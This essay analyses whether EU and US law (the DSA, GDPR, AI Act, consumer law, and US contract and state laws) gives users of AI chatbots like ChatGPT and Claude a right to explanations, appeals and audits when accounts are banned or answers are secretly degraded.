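The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that all hosting services must give users a statement of reasons, but only online platforms must also send copies to a public database, where outsiders can see them.

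Legal scholars disagree about whether a private chatbot is a hosting service. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that it isn't, because the model writes the text and the user only asks for it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept this for the answers but not for the prompts, because users write those themselves and expect ChatGPT to store them so that they can return to a conversation. The argument is reasonable, although few users would say they are requesting storage when they ask a question.

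Customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, are easier to classify. A user can upload instructions and files and publish the result in a searchable catalogue, so Lorente and Gardhouse consider public GPTs an online platform. They don't think a shared conversation is public enough, because readers need a link to find it.

If they are right, a user could have quite different rights against the same company, depending on what it restricted. She could take the removal of her public recipe GPT to an outside body, but if OpenAI closed her whole account over a private conversation, she might be entitled only to a statement of reasons.

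Article 17 fits the milder kinds of enforcement even less well. A refusal limits what the model writes, not the information the user stored. A lawyer could argue that the article applies to a fallback or hidden degradation because it suspends "part" of the service, but this reading is untested. Some bans may also fall outside the article, since it covers only restrictions based on information the user provided. A ban based on an unsupported country or a shared payment card may not count as one.

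### What OpenAI and Anthropic treat as covered

Anthropic applies the DSA to only part of Claude.ai. Its first report under the law, covering May to December 2025, concerns "some aspects" of the service, and the accompanying overview doesn't list them. Web search seems the most likely to be covered, because Anthropic reports that it and its outside search provider block web addresses that contain illegal material or break its rules. Anthropic also mentions action against accounts, but the overview doesn't make clear whether a ban over an ordinary private conversation would be covered.

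Part of the difficulty is that the Commission's reporting templates were designed mainly for websites where people post things. Anthropic notes that they don't always suit a service like Claude.ai, which is a fair complaint. But the company could still list the covered features in a sentence, so that users know when they can ask for a statement of reasons.

OpenAI's reports cover more. OpenAI says its 2024 report included ChatGPT accounts closed over content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, the developer forum and the video tool Sora 1. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but doesn't specify which. OpenAI also counted warnings as suspensions of service, so its suspension total overstates the number of users locked out.

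In its general policy, OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users of its reasons, which fits poorly with these reports. Where Article 17 applies, the company must tell them its reasons.

The law also requires companies to report the error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. This rate is close to the figure missing from Anthropic's ban totals. But each company measures its own errors, and only for the features it considers covered by the law.

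The European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the average for ChatGPT search at 185.6 million over the six months to September 2026. The extra duties that come with the designation apply from January 2027.

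The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it generates text but can also search the web, the law firm Burges Salmon reports. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that this leaves open whether ordinary chat is covered. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They add that chat might still be covered, because OpenAI must assess risks from systems "related" to the search engine.

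The designation requires OpenAI to study and reduce broad risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it doesn't give a banned user a new right to an explanation. Her right to one still depends on whether the part of ChatGPT she used is a hosting service.

### The hidden restriction of an X account

A Dutch court has ruled against X for hidden enforcement. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch X Premium subscriber, criticised the European Commission in a post on X. X then hid his account from search suggestions without telling him. On 5 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court found that X had broken Article 17, and also Article 12, which requires an effective point of contact for users, as Golunova (2024) reports in *[NL] District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*.

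X had argued that Article 17 didn't apply because the restriction affected his whole account instead of a particular post. The court rejected this argument. Accepting it would have rewarded the company for restricting more. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, described the ruling as the first he knew of on shadowbanning under Article 17, and the first award of damages under the DSA. The court later upheld penalty payments against X for failing to meet its obligations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

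Mekić's case resembles hidden degradation, because his account kept working and X gave him no sign of the restriction. But X is plainly an online platform, and other people could search for his name and notice that it was missing. By contrast, a user of Fable 5 in June 2026 would have struggled to show a court that Anthropic had weakened any of her answers. Other European courts also don't have to follow the Amsterdam decision.

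### Automated decisions and trade secrets

Someone the DSA doesn't cover may still have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it, the company must let the person obtain human review, give their side and contest the result. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

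Closing an account probably meets the test of significance, at least for someone who relies on it. Pandit and colleagues argue that suspensions and terminations have legal effects because they change a binding contract. Refusing a single question almost certainly doesn't meet the test. In between, being limited to a weaker model for a week might be significant for a professional programmer but trivial for someone planning a holiday.

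A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic role in deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. That year, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A classifier's score could raise the same issue when a reviewer nearly always confirms it.

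The Court of Justice dealt with trade secrets in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The credit agency claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing her a formula would not.

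The court also ruled that a company cannot refuse all disclosure by citing trade secrets. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then balances the two sides' interests. The secret stays out of public view, but the company no longer decides alone how much to disclose.

The company might tell the developer whose account was closed after she tested her server that it would have stayed open if she had verified that she owned the server. She could act on this explanation, and it reveals no threshold. But an attacker could also learn from it which document to forge, so the company would need to check ownership properly.

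The GDPR protects only individuals, so the agricultural firm that lost about 70 Claude accounts couldn't invoke it, though its employees might. Anyone can also request a copy of their personal data, whether or not software made the moderation decision. This may be the most useful right for a banned user who has no other way to see her conversations. The company normally has a month to reply, with up to two more for complex requests, and may withhold material to protect other people.

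### What the AI Act and consumer law add

The EU's AI Act adds little for an individual user. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a "high-risk" AI system contributes to certain decisions about them, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Deciding who may keep a chatbot account isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Companies must also tell people that they are talking to a machine, but the Act doesn't require them to disclose that they have instructed it to limit its answers. Users can complain to an authority, but only about a breach of the Act.

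Consumer law may be more relevant to hidden degradation. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content and services, a company can change an ongoing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason and the company clearly tells the customer. If the change harms the customer's use of the service in more than a minor way, she can generally end the contract within 30 days. A subscriber could argue that secretly weakened answers are such a change, but the company could reply that its safeguards were always part of the service.

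The contracts would favour the company if a user sued. All six providers whose terms Pandit and colleagues studied said the service could change without notice, and none promised a particular quality. The researchers consider such terms potentially unfair to consumers, and courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms. But the user would first have to establish what quality she was owed.

### The United States

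No general federal law in the United States requires an AI company to tell users why it banned them. Lenders, by contrast, must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, even when software made the decision. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies. Federal courts have also dismissed many lawsuits over closed social media accounts by applying Section 230, a law that protects online services' moderation decisions.

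The user's remaining recourse is the contract, which the company wrote. OpenAI's consumer terms have required private arbitration for most US disputes and limited the company's liability to a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater. A subscriber paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, which may be less than a lawyer would charge. A customer who paid for one model and secretly received weaker answers has a better claim than someone banned under an openly stated rule, because she can argue that the company misled her.

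Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that required large social media companies to explain moderation decisions. Texas also required companies to offer an appeal process and decide appeals within 14 business days. Florida required a "thorough rationale" for each decision. One federal appeals court upheld the Texas law, and another blocked Florida's explanation requirement as too burdensome.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the cases back without deciding whether states can require platforms to give reasons. The majority treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as constitutionally protected expression. Lower courts would have to ask whether the explanation rules burdened that expression too heavily. Even if such laws survive, the Texas one probably doesn't cover private chatbots, since it applies to services on which users communicate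 with each other. Florida's law defines a social media platform much more broadly, as almost any large online service that gives many users access to a server. A big chatbot company might fit that definition, although the law's duties mostly concern what users post.

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. In February 2025, it asked the public how technology companies "deny or degrade" access to their services because of what users say, including questions about shadowbans and confusing appeals. This request for comments does not require companies to notify anyone. The agency would have a stronger case against a company that promised to disclose restrictions and then hid one. Anthropic came close to this with its launch announcement for Fable 5, but it could point to the disclosure on page 13 of its system card.

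### A ban that mattered to other people

Notifying the user is sometimes not enough. In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, and that employees had debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI confirmed the ban and said it had not contacted the police at the time because it had seen no credible or imminent plan to cause serious harm.

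OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had since loosened its criteria for contacting the police, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting.

The ban may have been correct and properly explained to the user, but the people most at risk knew nothing about it. The families had no decision to appeal. Outsiders only learned that OpenAI had considered a warning because journalists found out.

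Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Whether this covers a private conversation with a chatbot depends on whether the chatbot service counts as hosting, which is unsettled.

Lower thresholds for reporting users to the police also put more harmless people under suspicion. Suppose a company reports 1,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and two belong to people who would have attacked someone. Police may question the owners of the other 998, including novelists and people in despair who thought they were writing in private. Companies could at least publish how many accounts they report to the police without an official request, and have someone outside the company review a sample of the cases they decided not to report.

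### Checking without publishing detection methods

A confidential audit lets someone outside the company inspect its classifiers and records without making them public. The DSA requires yearly independent audits of very large services, at the company's expense, and ChatGPT's search function now falls under this rule. To check for hidden enforcement, an auditor could compare the records of interventions and notices. If a service logged 500,000 fallbacks in a month but only 497,000 notices, it failed to tell users in 3,000 cases. The service could publish its notice rate of 99.4% without helping anyone evade a classifier.

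That comparison works only if the logs are complete, so an auditor should also send test requests through ordinary accounts, check that each intervention appears in the logs, and inspect any software that can alter an answer. If this took 1,000 hours at €200 an hour, it would cost €200,000, which a large AI company could easily afford but a start-up might not. The auditor's independence is a bigger problem, since the company chooses and pays the firm that judges it. A yearly audit could also miss a safeguard that lasted two days, as Anthropic's hidden one did, unless the company had to keep the logs.

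Outside appeal bodies look at individual cases, which audits mostly don't. They would be fairly cheap. About 356,000 of the appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 had not led to a reversal. If 5% of those appeals went to an outside body that charged the company €100 per case, Anthropic would owe about €1.8 million. The law firm Freshfields warns that companies also need enough staff to respond to each case in good faith.

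These bodies depend on the company's cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes with social media companies. In its first reporting period, it had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube cases by the end of August because YouTube had sent it no content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. To review a ban from an AI service, such a body would need the conversation and the reason for the ban. A banned user who can't export her data may be unable to supply either.

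The technology industry has objections too. In *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), the trade association CCIA asks for common standards of expertise, limits on fees, data security rules and protection against abuse. The concern about expertise is well founded for AI, because a reviewer who knows about hate speech may not be able to tell a penetration test from an attack. People also can't appeal a restriction they don't know about, so appeals would not catch hidden degradation.

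Regulators can demand more than an auditor or an appeal body can. For the largest services, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, carry out inspections, and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also compare what a company tells users with what its systems do. Researchers approved by national regulators can request internal data to study broad risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that other researchers can get only data already public on the service's interface, which is of little use for studying private conversations.

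This supervision needs specialist staff, and the companies pay for part of it. The yearly fee can't exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss may pay nothing, however much supervision it needs. Investigations can take years. A government with access to enforcement records might be tempted to influence whom a company restricts, or to read what people have typed. Mekić's case shows why users might worry, since his post criticised the Commission, which supervises X.

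The Commission's special powers and the yearly audits cover only services that reach the 45 million threshold. Anthropic calculated that its services were "well below" it in the six months to October 2025. Unless that changes, neither will apply to Claude, even though Anthropic bans millions of accounts.
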